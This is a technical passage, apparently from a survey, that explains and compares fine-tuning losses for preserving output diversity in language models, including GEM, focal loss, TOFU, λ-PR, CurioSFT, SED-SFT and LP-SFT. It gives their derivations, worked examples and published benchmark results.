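The methods so far add something to the training data, such as extra responses, writers' tags or plans. A developer can also leave the data unchanged and replace cross-entropy with a loss that leads the model to assign less probability to the demonstrated tokens. This requires no labels and almost no extra computing, and it works with any base model. But such a loss contains no information about which alternatives are good, so the results depend heavily on which other tokens gain probability.

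### Adding an entropy bonus

The most obvious approach is to reward entropy directly. At one step of a response, let $q_k$ be the probability that the demonstrators use token $k$ next and $p_k$ the probability that the model gives it. With natural logarithms, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k - \gamma H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the size of the bonus.

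A model computes a score for every token, called a logit, and turns the logits $z_k$ into probabilities with $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Training on this loss moves the logit of token $k$ in proportion to

$$q_k - p_k + \gamma\, p_k\left(-\log p_k - H(p)\right).$$

The $q_k - p_k$ term comes from cross-entropy and lowers the logit of every token that the demonstrators never use, in proportion to the token's probability. The rest comes from the entropy bonus, which raises the logit of any token whose $-\log p_k$ exceeds the entropy. For a token with $q_k = 0$, the bonus outweighs cross-entropy when $p_k < e^{-H(p) - 1/\gamma}$. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and an entropy of 0.5, this threshold is about 0.00003. Training then lowers the logit of a nonsensical token with a probability of one in a thousand, but raises the logit of one with a probability of one in a million.

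An entropy bonus in the loss raises the probability of wrong tokens. This does no harm for a single token, but a vocabulary can have more than 100,000 wrong ones. If exactly one token is right and 128,000 are wrong, a bonus with weight $\gamma = 0.1$ makes the loss lowest when the wrong tokens together get about 23% of the probability. The same bonus hardly affects a choice between two good tokens, changing an 80/20 split to about 78/22.

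Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, tested this loss on Llama-3.1-8B with bonuses of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The 0.1 bonus gave the best overall results, but one of the model's answers about Atlantis contained the phrase "documentaryéhoFLICT film" and ended with a stray "python".

They blame the gradient of the entropy with respect to the probability, $-(1 + \log p_k)$, which grows without limit as $p_k$ approaches zero. Klypa and Cherednichenko correctly point out that training works through the logits, where the entropy gradient instead shrinks to zero along with $p_k$. But the cross-entropy gradient for a rare wrong token shrinks faster, so the entropy bonus still outweighs it, and small increases in the probabilities of many such tokens can add up across a large vocabulary.

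### How GEM shares out the correction

Li and colleagues' own method, GEM (game-theoretic entropy maximization), is meant to limit how much probability plausible words lose when a demonstration doesn't contain them, such as "tea" when the demonstration has "I like coffee". Compared with cross-entropy, GEM lowers the probability of the model's most likely tokens more and that of other tokens less.

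To do this, GEM uses an auxiliary distribution $r$ over the next token, chosen to maximise

$$\sum_k r_k \log p_k + \beta H(r).$$

The sum favours tokens that the model considers likely, and the entropy term stops $r$ from putting everything on the likeliest one. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to add up to one, gives

$$r_k = \frac{p_k^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\beta}}.$$

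For $\beta$ below 1, $r$ is a sharpened copy of the model's own distribution. The model then trains on the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GEM}} = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k + \sum_k r_k \log p_k,$$

treating $r$ as a constant. This is the game in the name, with one player adjusting the model and the other adjusting $r$. The second player needs no network of its own, because the formula gives $r$ directly, so training costs nearly the same as with cross-entropy.

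The logits now move in proportion to $q_k - r_k$ instead of $q_k - p_k$. On average they stop moving when $r = q$, which means $p_k^{1/\beta} \propto q_k$, so the optimum is

$$p_k^\star = \frac{q_k^{\beta}}{\sum_j q_j^{\beta}}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, this is ordinary cross-entropy. With $\beta = 0$, $r$ puts all its weight on the model's most probable token, and the update stops once the demonstrated token becomes the most probable. Li and colleagues used $\beta = 0.7$ in their experiments.

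They illustrate the cross-entropy update with a vocabulary of four tokens that have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, where the demonstration contains token 3. Cross-entropy changes the logits in proportion to $(-0.4, -0.3, +0.8, -0.1)$. The paper breaks this into transfers from each of the other tokens to token 3, but its printed version sends the 0.4 from token 1 to token 4 by mistake. The correct breakdown is

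$$0.4\,(-1,0,1,0) + 0.3\,(0,-1,1,0) + 0.1\,(0,0,1,-1).$$

For GEM with $\beta = 0.7$, we raise each probability to the power $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$, which gives 0.270, 0.179, 0.100 and 0.037. Dividing by their sum, 0.587, gives $r = (0.460, 0.305, 0.171, 0.064)$. The table also shows the probabilities after adding each full change to the logits, which is a far larger step than real training would take.

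| Token | Before | Logit change, cross-entropy | Logit change, GEM | After cross-entropy | After GEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | −0.400 | −0.460 | 0.261 | 0.246 |
| 2 | 0.300 | −0.300 | −0.305 | 0.217 | 0.216 |
| 3 (demonstrated) | 0.200 | +0.800 | +0.829 | 0.434 | 0.447 |
| 4 | 0.100 | −0.100 | −0.064 | 0.088 | 0.092 |

Compared with cross-entropy, GEM lowers the most likely token more and the rarest token less. It also raises the demonstrated token slightly more at this point, and becomes the gentler loss only once that token is the most likely. If the demonstrated token has a probability of 0.99 and one alternative has the rest, cross-entropy raises the demonstrated token's logit in proportion to 0.01, and GEM in proportion to only 0.0014.

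GEM slows memorisation in this way, but does not prevent it with $\beta = 0.7$. If a prompt has only one recorded response and the model can memorise it, $q$ puts all its probability on that response, and 1 raised to the power 0.7 is still 1. With enough training, the model would therefore end up giving only that response.

When demonstrators vary, GEM's optimum is flatter than their real distribution. For our 80/20 split between prose and lists, assuming the format again depends on a single token, $0.8^{0.7} = 0.855$ and $0.2^{0.7} = 0.324$. After rescaling, the model writes prose 72.5% of the time and lists 27.5%. Rarer options gain proportionally more, so a style that 2% of demonstrators use would rise to about 6%, as would a mistake that 2% of them make. GEM therefore suits a developer who wants more varied attempts. Its optimum is wrong for reproducing a population's answers, although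 the trained model could still come closer to them than a cross-entropy model that has become too narrow.

### What GEM did for Llama-3.1-8B

Li and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the Llama-3.1-8B base model, one with cross-entropy and the other with GEM. They trained each copy for three passes over UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 prompts with responses written by language models.

| Measure | Cross-entropy | GEM |
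|---|---|---|
| Token entropy on held-out responses | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Programming (HumanEval): single attempt (%) | 32.7 | 32.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval): pass@100 (%) | 75.5 | 82.5 |
| Chat: win rate with one answer (%) | 24.5 | 24.9 |
| Chat: win rate with the best of 32 answers (%) | 47.3 | 50.4 |
| Average loss on six standard tests, compared with the base model (points) | 1.5 | 0.3 |

The extra variety therefore made single answers no worse and improved results when the model had many attempts. The gain on HumanEval was about 11 of its 164 problems. GEM also needed about half as many samples as cross-entropy to reach the same pass rate. Two common ways to reduce overfitting, weight decay and adding noise to the input embeddings, left entropy almost unchanged, at 0.41 and 0.43.

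In the chat test, the same reward model chose the best of the 32 answers and gave the scores behind the win rate against GPT-4's answers. The gain of 3.1 points therefore shows only that GEM produced more answers that this reward model rates highly, which people may or may not prefer. The best-of-32 win rate changed gradually with $\beta$, from 47.5% at $\beta = 1$ to 49.4% at 0.8, 50.4% at 0.7 and 50.1% at 0.6.

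In a separate check on 100 chat prompts, Li and colleagues compared both models with the base model, which received five worked examples in its prompt. On a 0 to 100 scale of how varied the wording was, the base model scored 73.6, the cross-entropy model 71.1 and the GEM model 75.4. Embedding distance gave the same order. The GEM model's answers were more varied than the base model's, as one would expect from a loss that flattens the output without aiming at any particular earlier distribution. The examples in the prompt probably narrowed the base model's answers, as the researchers note.

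Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from GEM in *Beyond Distribution Matching*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on UltraFeedback for one pass and sampled every model at temperature 0.6 for mathematics and 0.8 for code.

| Test | Base model | Cross-entropy | GEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, pass@1 (%) | 48.1 | 28.0 | 22.2 |
| MATH-500, pass@4 (%) | 71.2 | 54.9 | 47.7 |
| HumanEval+, pass@1 (%) | 45.5 | 44.2 | 22.9 |
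| HumanEval+, pass@4 (%) | 71.6 | 69.6 | 46.3 |

Here GEM lowered accuracy on single attempts and didn't make up for the loss over four attempts. The GEM results come from a single training run, and the paper uses them as a baseline for a rival method. But the gap on code is too large to dismiss, and it shows that GEM doesn't preserve variety with almost no loss of accuracy in every model, as it did in Llama.

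### Is GEM only a higher temperature?

The main objection to GEM is that its optimum can be matched without a new loss. At that optimum, the model's probabilities are the demonstrators' probabilities raised to the power $\beta$ and rescaled, which is the same as sampling from the demonstrators' distribution at a temperature of $1/\beta$. A perfectly trained GEM model with $\beta = 0.7$ would therefore behave like a perfectly trained cross-entropy model sampled at a temperature of 1.43.

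Klypa and Cherednichenko prove something stronger, that the two are equivalent at every training step. Take the sharpened distribution $r$, which is what the model would produce at temperature $\beta$, and train it with cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_\beta = -\beta \sum_k q_k \log r_k.$$

Unlike in GEM, the gradient now passes through $r$. Since $\log r_k = z_k/\beta - \log\sum_j e^{z_j/\beta}$, the derivative with respect to $z_k$ is

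$$-\beta \cdot \frac{1}{\beta}\,(q_k - r_k) = r_k - q_k,$$

which is the same as GEM's. GEM is thus ordinary cross-entropy with the logits divided by $\beta$ during training but not afterwards. The proof covers the basic form of GEM. Li and colleagues' experiments also weighted each token by a factor designed to stay nearly constant, so the result should nearly apply to them too.

This equivalence lets a developer implement GEM just by dividing the logits by $\beta$ before computing the usual loss. It also means that sampling a perfectly trained GEM model at temperature $\beta$ reproduces the demonstrators' distribution. If a product always samples at temperature 0.7, the cross-entropy model's 80/20 split would become 88/12, but a GEM model trained with $\beta = 0.7$ would give 80/20.

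Klypa and Cherednichenko nevertheless defend GEM. They argue that SFT makes too few updates, and noisy ones, to reach the shared optimum, so the two methods end up with different weights. Before any updates, the GEM model is the base model, while the cross-entropy alternative is the base model sampled at temperature 1.43, which raises the probability of all its unlikely tokens. The two would match only after unlimited training. Because SFT stops before then, GEM may leave tokens that the demonstrations hardly affect near their original probabilities, whereas sampling at the higher temperature would make the nonsensical ones more likely. Li and colleagues similarly argue that a higher temperature moves probability into the tail, while GEM preserves the probability already there.

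A little evidence suggests that the GEM and cross-entropy models differ in more than temperature. Temperature can't change which token is most likely, so if it were the only difference, the two models would give the same answers when both always choose the top token. When the Llama models did this on GSM8K, they answered 49.7% of problems correctly after cross-entropy training and 51.3% after GEM. The GEM model's weights had also moved less from the base model's. However, two runs of the same loss with different random seeds could easily differ by 1.6 points, so the accuracy gap isn't strong evidence that GEM is better.

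None of the three studies that tested both losses checked whether GEM gives better answers than cross-entropy at an equally flat setting, which is the comparison that matters in practice. A fair test would sample the cross-entropy model at $1/0.7$ times the GEM model's temperature. Li and colleagues sampled both at 0.6. If each model reached its loss's optimum, this would give 91/9 for cross-entropy and 83/17 for GEM on our example, so GEM had the flatter distribution throughout. Sampling the cross-entropy model at about 0.86 would have controlled for this difference when measuring the gains in pass@100 and the best-of-32 win rate. Wang and colleagues also used equal temperatures, which could explain part of GEM's poor accuracy in their tests. Klypa and Cherednichenko used equal temperatures for creative tasks, but for mathematics they lowered GEM's to 0.3 and left cross-entropy's at 1.0.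 Claims about GEM's gains in variety need a temperature sweep, because the gains could be mostly a temperature effect.

Tests of other methods suggest that raising the sampling temperature is a limited substitute for changing the training. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports that an OLMo model needed a temperature of about 1.9 to match the entropy of its training data, and that its text then had worse precision and was less probable under an outside model than the training data. Moving to the closest distribution with the required entropy gave much better results on both measures. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), raising a base model's temperature to 2.6 brought its pass@100 on HumanEval+ to 91.0%, but the paper's fine-tuning method scored 5 points higher and produced correct programs that varied more in structure. These studies show that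 a change in training can work better than raising the temperature, but neither tested whether GEM does.

### Giving more weight to poorly predicted tokens

A loss can also keep the output flatter by paying less attention to tokens that the model already predicts well. Focal loss comes from computer vision, where researchers use it when some categories are much rarer than others. If $\hat{p}$ is the model's probability for the demonstrated token, the loss for that token is

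$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FL}} = -(1-\hat{p})^{\gamma}\log \hat{p}.$$

In this formula $\gamma$ controls how strongly the loss ignores well-predicted tokens. The gradient equals the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

$$g(\hat{p}, \gamma) = (1-\hat{p})^{\gamma} - \gamma\,\hat{p}\,(1-\hat{p})^{\gamma-1}\log\hat{p}.$$

With $\gamma = 3$, which Klypa and Cherednichenko chose, this multiplier is 1.11 when $\hat{p} = 0.01$, 1.29 at 0.1, 0.38 at 0.5 and 0.004 at 0.9. Training on a demonstrated token almost stops once the model gives it a probability of 0.9. Moderately unlikely tokens get slightly more weight than very unlikely ones, which is sensible because some of the very unlikely tokens are errors in the data.

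The reweighting changes what the model learns in the long run. For a single choice between prose and lists, where 80% of the examples use prose, focal loss with $\gamma = 3$ is lowest when the model writes prose about 59% of the time. Cross-entropy would raise that share to 80%, but focal loss gives the prose examples less weight because the model predicts them better.

Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) introduce the λ-PR loss in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*. "PR" stands for precision and recall, the measures of quality and coverage from the second section. They explain why a higher temperature often fails to improve recall. At most points in a text, only a few next tokens make sense. They estimate that in competitive programming, the tokens holding 90% of the probability make up 0.03% of the vocabulary. Raising the temperature makes neglected good tokens more likely, but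 it also makes the far more numerous bad tokens more likely, so recall may rise a little at first and then falls. They conclude that a developer should train for recall and then lower the temperature if the output needs more precision.

The λ-PR loss multiplies the cross-entropy of the demonstrated token at position $l$ of a response of length $L$ by the weight

$$w = \lambda^{(l-1)/L}\;\mathbb{1}[\hat{p} \le \delta]\;\frac{\hat{p}}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\hat{p}}, \qquad \delta = \frac{\alpha\lambda^{1/L}}{1-(1-\alpha)\lambda^{1/L}}.$$

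The factor $\mathbb{1}[\hat{p} \le \delta]$ is 1 when the model gives the demonstrated token a probability of at most $\delta$ and 0 otherwise, so training skips tokens that already have a higher probability. The fraction reduces the weight of tokens with probabilities below about $\alpha$, which may be errors. The power of $\lambda$ reduces the weight of later tokens. When $\lambda = 1$, the threshold $\delta$ is also 1 and training skips no tokens.

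The threshold can be extremely low for smaller $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 10^{-5}$, one of the settings in the paper, the formula gives $\delta \approx 0.0004$ for a response of 100 tokens. Taken literally, this means the model learns only from tokens to which it gives a probability below $\delta$. This changes the loss drastically, and the results depend heavily on the model and the settings. The table compares the precision and recall, in percent, of λ-PR and standard training on stories written from prompts.

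| Model | Precision: standard → λ-PR | Recall: standard → λ-PR |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 81.4 → 81.3 | 8.9 → 12.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.4 → 59.9 | 8.1 → 19.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B tuned on Alpaca | 83.3 → 57.1 | 4.4 → 26.9 |

OLMo-1B gained coverage with almost no drop in precision, but the larger models lost a great deal of precision. Verine and colleagues also swept the temperature from 0.1 to 1.8 for OLMo-1B, a fairer test than GEM has had. At the same precision, their loss functions reached higher recall than standard training. They note that these loss functions can be less stable in training.

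Their results on Python problems need more careful reading because they define recall as pass@100 minus pass@1, so a model can raise its recall by getting worse at single attempts. For OLMo-1B, λ-PR raised recall from 36.6 to 48.1 while pass@1 fell from 42.0% to 6.4%. Pass@100, the sum of the two, fell from 78.6% to 54.5%, so the model solved fewer problems even with a hundred attempts. For the larger Llama model, pass@100 rose from 47.8% to 50.4%.

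### TOFU, a combination of GEM and focal loss

Klypa and Cherednichenko built their own loss, Tempered Focal loss or TOFU, to counter the two causes of narrowing that they propose, forgetting (with the GEM part) and the neglect of rare patterns (with the focal part). For a demonstrated token with model probability $\hat{p}$ and sharpened probability $\hat{r}$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TOFU}} = -g(\hat{p},\gamma)\,\beta\log\hat{r}.$$

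Training treats the multiplier $g$ as a constant, so the gradient is GEM's gradient times $g$. The multiplier uses the original probability $\hat{p}$ because sharpening makes unlikely tokens even less likely, so a multiplier based on the sharpened probability $\hat{r}$ could put too much weight on them.

They set $\beta = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 3$. The following table gives the split each loss would produce in the 80/20 example with unlimited training, assuming a single choice between two tokens.

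| Loss | Prose/lists at the optimum | Entropy (bits) | Loss measured against the demonstrators (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 80/20 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| GEM, β = 0.7 | 72.5/27.5 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Focal loss, γ = 3 | 59/41 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| TOFU, β = 0.8 and γ = 3 | 59/41 | 0.98 | 0.87 |

Real training stops well before these points, but the table shows why comparing the losses by diversity alone can mislead. At these settings, the losses push the output distribution toward different amounts of flatness, so a higher diversity score may only mean that a loss flattens more.

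A developer can check whether a finished model needs flattening by comparing its average token entropy with its cross-entropy loss per token on held-out demonstrations. The two are equal if the model matches its demonstrators. If the entropy is much lower than the loss, the model is overconfident, and some flattening would probably bring it closer to the demonstrators. If the entropy is higher, the training loss or the sampling temperature has already flattened the distribution too much.

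### The losses compared on six models

Klypa and Cherednichenko tested all these losses in the Alpaca experiment from the first section. The table averages their results over the six models and uses the same scores for overlap (lower is more varied) and quality. The last two columns give NoveltyBench's count of distinct answers out of ten and its utility score.

| Training | Stories: overlap | Stories: quality | Requests: overlap | Requests: quality | Distinct answers | Utility |
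|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 23.4 | 4.6 | 43.6 | 4.1 | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| Focal loss | 15.7 | 4.5 | 27.8 | 4.0 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| GEM | 13.2 | 4.4 | 25.9 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 3.8 |
| TOFU | 12.0 | 4.4 | 20.9 | 4.0 | 8.2 | 3.7 |
| λ-PR | 4.1 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 9.4 | 1.2 |

TOFU had less overlap than GEM and focal loss for every model on both tasks, at nearly the same judged quality as GEM. Its lead is clearest in wording; on NoveltyBench, which groups answers by meaning, it gave only 0.2 more distinct answers than GEM and had slightly lower utility. The λ-PR models had by far the most varied output, with nine distinct answers out of ten, but it was mostly unusable, and their utility was close to the minimum of 1.

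On a second training set, UltraFeedback, the losses ranked similarly for diversity, but the flatter ones compared less favourably on utility. The average number of distinct answers rose from 7.4 with cross-entropy to 9.1 with TOFU, while average utility fell from 2.7 to 2.4. Utility was also 2.4 with GEM, and 2.6 with focal loss. Whether a flatter loss helps someone who wants several good answers therefore depends on the demonstrations.

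The jokes from Mistral-12B show both effects. After TOFU training, the model stopped repeating the same two jokes and produced a good one about an alligator in a vest being an investigator. Another output, that firefighters fight "because they have nine lives", was new but not a joke.

This comparison has two weaknesses besides the lack of a temperature sweep. Klypa and Cherednichenko chose the settings for focal loss and TOFU by testing Mistral-12B on ARC, a science exam, and the chosen settings also gave the best utility on NoveltyBench. But they left GEM and λ-PR at their published settings. A slightly lower $\beta$ might have given GEM the same diversity as TOFU.

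GEM and TOFU seemed to preserve factual knowledge about as well as cross-entropy did. On ARC, the six models averaged 69.7% after cross-entropy, 70.0% after GEM and 69.8% after TOFU. On MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, the averages were 57.1%, 57.2% and 56.8%. With λ-PR, they fell to 62.3% on ARC and 49.2% on MMLU. But the models always chose the most likely token on these tests, so the scores measure whether the right answer remained the most likely one, not how often a user would get it when answers are sampled. If GEM lowered the probability of a right answer from 80% to 72.5%, the score would stay the same, but sampled answers would be wrong more than a third more often. Scoring sampled answers to the same questions would measure any loss of accuracy.

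The safety results are also less reassuring than the paper suggests. Klypa and Cherednichenko measured how often the models complied with 100 malicious instructions, sampling ten responses to each at temperature 1. Four of the six models complied at least 86% of the time under every loss, so they had little room to get worse. The other two, Qwen-3-8B and Phi-4-14B, had previous safety training.

| Model | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | GEM | TOFU |
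|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 54.4% | 54.3% | 61.9% | 56.8% |
| Phi-4-14B | 49.3% | 52.8% | 56.7% | 52.4% |

The paper concludes that TOFU does not increase harmful compliance in these models, but it reports rises of 2.4 and 3.1 points under TOFU and more than 7 points under GEM. On a second set of harmful prompts, the changes were smaller, and TOFU's included both increases and decreases. The increases under TOFU could be noise. GEM's are more worrying and have a plausible cause: when a model mostly refuses, flattening its output distribution makes compliance more common.

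For mathematics, Klypa and Cherednichenko trained three specialised models on 100,000 worked solutions and sampled 16 answers to each test problem. The table shows the average results across the three models.

| Test | pass@16 (%): cross-entropy | GEM | TOFU | Mean success (%): cross-entropy | GEM | TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 78.2 | 77.9 | 79.7 | 46.9 | 49.6 | 45.7 |
| MinervaMath | 31.1 | 33.8 | 37.1 | 13.2 | 13.3 | 12.5 |
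| GSM8K | 79.0 | 73.9 | 82.5 | 54.2 | 56.1 | 48.7 |

TOFU models solved more problems at least once but got fewer individual attempts right, which suggests that they explored more approaches. The drop in mean success rate was sometimes large. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's rate fell from 60.1% to 46.8%.

The different sampling temperatures make these figures hard to interpret. At temperature 1, results for GEM and TOFU varied so much between runs that the ranking of the losses depended on chance, so the researchers sampled both at 0.3 and kept cross-entropy at 1.0. The lower temperature may explain both GEM's better mean success and its poor pass@16 on GSM8K. It makes TOFU's wider coverage more impressive, since lowering the temperature normally reduces variety, but the cross-entropy model might also have solved more problems at a lower temperature.

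The need to lower the sampling temperature points to a drawback of all these losses, which is that they apply at every token. A loss that keeps several openings to a proof available also gives more probability to wrong digits in a sum, where only one token is right. *SED-SFT* (2026) argues that preserving diversity at some tokens is unnecessary and may reduce accuracy, which is the reason for using losses that act only on selected tokens.

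## Protecting the base model's alternatives at selected tokens

In a worked solution to a quadratic equation, the words "We can" might lead to "factor", "complete the square" or "use the formula", and any of these could be right. After "7 × 8 =", the only right answer is 56. The losses in the previous section flatten the next-token probabilities in both places, which causes mistakes where only one answer is right. Three methods from 2026 try to avoid those mistakes.

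Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *LP-SFT*, studied where models are uncertain. At each position they took the 30 most likely tokens and worked out how many of them were serious options. In chat, code and mathematics data, positions clustered around 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 about equally likely options. (Some of the exact ties may come from rounding, because models often compute with only two or three significant digits.)

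Their examples show that a model can be uncertain even where there is no useful choice to make. After "Now," in one algebra solution, the model was split evenly among "divide", "let" and "we", which could lead to different steps. In another, the choice was between "multiply both sides of" and "multiply both sides by", which differ only in wording. In an academic reference, five digits were equally likely at one place in a page number, presumably because the model had no way to predict the correct digit. A method that selects tokens by entropy will select all three kinds of token.

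A uniform entropy bonus interferes most with learning at tokens that have no valid alternatives to preserve. Suppose that after "We can" the model gives "factor" a probability of 40%, "complete" 30%, "use" 20% and "graph" 10%, and that after "7 × 8 =" it gives "56" 97% and three wrong numbers 1% each. If the demonstration contains "factor" and "56", cross-entropy raises their logits in proportion to 0.60 and 0.03. By the formula in the previous section, an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.06 reduces these updates by 0.0087 and 0.0080, which is 1.5% of the update for "factor" and 27% of the update for "56".

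*Learning While Staying Curious* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested such bonuses while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A weight of 0.06 raised token entropy but did not improve pass@32. Much smaller weights barely raised entropy, while weights of 0.08 or more made some distributions nearly uniform and training unstable. On three tests of general and scientific knowledge, the model averaged 51.3% without a bonus, 50.4% with a bonus on all tokens, and 52.3% with a bonus on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy.

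### CurioSFT: more entropy where there is already some

Their own method, CurioSFT, pulls the model towards a "teacher", which is a copy of the model with its distribution flattened by a higher temperature. The temperature varies from token to token. If the entropy at position $t$ is $H_t$ nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), the method aims to raise it by

$$\Delta_t = \frac{\Delta_{\max}}{1 + e^{-\gamma (H_t - H_{\text{pivot}})}},$$

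with $\Delta_{\max} = 0.5$, $\gamma = 2$ and $H_{\text{pivot}} = 1.2$. A search finds the temperature that produces this increase, within limits of 1.1 and 1.5. An absurd word still stays less likely than a sensible one, because temperature keeps the tokens in the same order.

The loss for demonstrated token $y_t$, with model probability $p(y_t)$ and teacher probability $\tilde p(y_t)$, is

$$-\log p(y_t) + \frac{1}{2}\left(\log\frac{p(y_t)}{\tilde p(y_t)}\right)^2.$$

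The second term multiplies the cross-entropy update by $1 - \log(p/\tilde p)$. The paper's formula doesn't specify which token this term uses, but the demonstrated token is the natural reading.

In the example, the entropy after "We can" is 1.28 nats and the desired increase is 0.27. The entropy can't rise that much with only four options, so the temperature goes to its limit of 1.5 and the teacher gives "factor" a probability of 35%. After "7 × 8 =", the entropy is only 0.17 nats, the temperature stays at its minimum of 1.1, and the teacher gives "56" a probability of 95.5%. The table compares the effects at the start of training, when the teacher and the model have the same weights.

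| Rule | Share of the update cancelled for "factor" | For "56" |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform entropy bonus, weight 0.06 | 1.5% | 27% |
| CurioSFT | 13% | 1.5% |

Every five training steps, an update moves the teacher's weights towards those of the model being fine-tuned, so the teacher is not the frozen base model. As printed, the update replaces 99% of the teacher's weights each time. If the researchers meant to keep 99%, which is the more common convention, about a third of the original weights would remain after their three training passes.

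They trained on 46,000 mathematics problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, then trained several of the resulting models for 500 steps with reinforcement learning. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests and on the three knowledge tests.

| Training | Mathematics (%) | Knowledge (%) | Token entropy (nats) | Seconds per step | Mathematics after reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
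| Cross-entropy | 48.5 | 51.3 | 0.31 | 43.2 | 53.7 |
| Uniform entropy bonus | 48.1 | 50.4 | 0.36 | 44.6 | – |
| GEM | 49.3 | 53.7 | 0.66 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
| CurioSFT, fixed temperature of 1.3 | 49.8 | 52.2 | 0.45 | 51.9 | – |
| CurioSFT | 51.0 | 54.2 | 0.43 | 53.9 | 58.7 |

The fixed-temperature version had slightly more entropy than the full method but was less accurate on both sets of tests, which is good evidence for varying the temperature by token. CurioSFT's lead over cross-entropy also doubled after reinforcement learning, from 2.5 points to 5.0. The lead grew on two other models as well, from 1.6 to 2.3 points on Qwen3-4B-Base and from 0.5 to 2.0 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One would expect these gains if the preserved alternatives helped reinforcement learning, although the tables have no error bars.

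"Preserved" may be the wrong word, though, because CurioSFT was adding entropy that the base model never had. The base model's token entropy was 0.15 nats, half that of the cross-entropy model. The tables also give average accuracy rather than pass@k, so they don't show how many more problems the model could solve with repeated attempts.

### SED-SFT: leaving confident predictions alone

*SED-SFT* uses a simpler rule to find the open positions. It adds up the probabilities of the model's $k$ most likely tokens and encourages diversity only where the total is below a threshold $\tau$. The loss is

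$$-\log p(y_t) + \lambda M_t\left(p(y_t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2,$$

where $M_t$ is 1 at the selected positions and 0 elsewhere. In the main setting, $k = 2$, $\lambda = 1$ and the threshold selects about 30% of positions. The rule uses the current model's predictions, so it needs no second model and adds almost no computation.

The added term pulls the demonstrated token's probability $p$ towards 0.5. With $\lambda = 1$, it cancels a share $2p(p - \frac{1}{2})$ of the cross-entropy update, which is 48% when $p = 0.8$. It never reverses the update, so the loss is still lowest when $p = 1$. For "56", with $p = 0.97$, the term would cancel 91% of the update, but the mask prevents this because the top two tokens there have 98% of the probability. For "factor", with $p = 0.4$, the term increases the update by 8%, and it continues to speed up learning until $p$ reaches 0.5.

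A mask based on the top two tokens can't distinguish a choice between two options from a position with one right answer. If a single token decides between prose and a list, the probabilities of those two options add up to 1 whether the split is 80/20 or 50/50, just as the top two probabilities do when only one token is right. Using $k = 1$ would distinguish the two cases, but it gave worse results in the paper's tests.

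The researchers fine-tuned two instruction-tuned models on 20,000 examples, then applied reinforcement learning with 2,069 mathematics problems. The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics tests. It includes DFT (dynamic fine-tuning), a loss that gives more weight to tokens to which the model already assigns high probability.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B: SFT (%) | Llama: after reinforcement learning (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: SFT (%) | Qwen: after reinforcement learning (%) |
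|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 22.25 | 35.65 | 43.33 | 56.00 |
| GEM | 20.58 | 32.66 | 40.89 | 55.46 |
| DFT | 25.43 | 30.95 | 54.24 | 55.36 |
| SED-SFT, no mask | 21.48 | 35.10 | 42.24 | 56.60 |
| SED-SFT | 22.04 | 37.71 | 42.29 | 57.20 |

SED-SFT was slightly less accurate than cross-entropy before reinforcement learning and more accurate after it. DFT had the best results after SFT and the worst after reinforcement learning. A developer who chose a loss by its single-answer accuracy after SFT would have picked the wrong one for both models. The Llama model's answers to AIME problems also overlapped less with each other in wording when it was trained with SED-SFT (Self-BLEU of 35.6) than with cross-entropy (43.1) or DFT (51.3). The paper doesn't report pass@k.

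The size of the gain is doubtful. For Llama, excluding 70% of positions gave 37.71%, but excluding 50% or 80% gave 35.73% and 35.68%, practically the same as cross-entropy. More than half of the mask's advantage over the unmasked version came from one test, GAOKAO, where the masked version scored 53.0% and the unmasked version 41.0%. The researchers sampled most tests only once. GEM lowered accuracy after reinforcement learning in this study but raised it in the CurioSFT experiments. The two studies used different models and data, so neither result is likely to hold everywhere.

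### LP-SFT: keeping the alternatives in proportion

LP-SFT selects tokens within each position instead of selecting positions. It takes the frozen base model's ten most likely tokens and removes the demonstrated one, leaving a set $A_t$. It then rescales the probabilities in this set to add up to one, for the base model ($\hat q_t$) and for the model in training ($\hat p_t$), and penalises any difference:

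$$-\log p(y_t) + \mu \sum_{v \in A_t} \hat q_t(v) \log\frac{\hat q_t(v)}{\hat p_t(v)},$$

with $\mu = 1$ in the main experiments.

With the base model's probabilities in our example, "complete", "use" and "graph" should stay in the ratio 3:2:1. Cross-entropy alone lowers their logits in proportion to their probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, so the logit of the most likely alternative falls most. LP-SFT corrects this without fixing their total probability, so if "factor" rises to 90%, the others can shrink to 5%, 3.3% and 1.7%. After "7 × 8 =", preserving the ratio between the three wrong numbers has no benefit, but it does no harm because "56" can still approach 100%.

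Removing the demonstrated token keeps the penalty from working against the training, and rescaling keeps it from pushing probability into the alternatives as a group. Wang, Bi and colleagues report that leaving out either step substantially weakened the gains.

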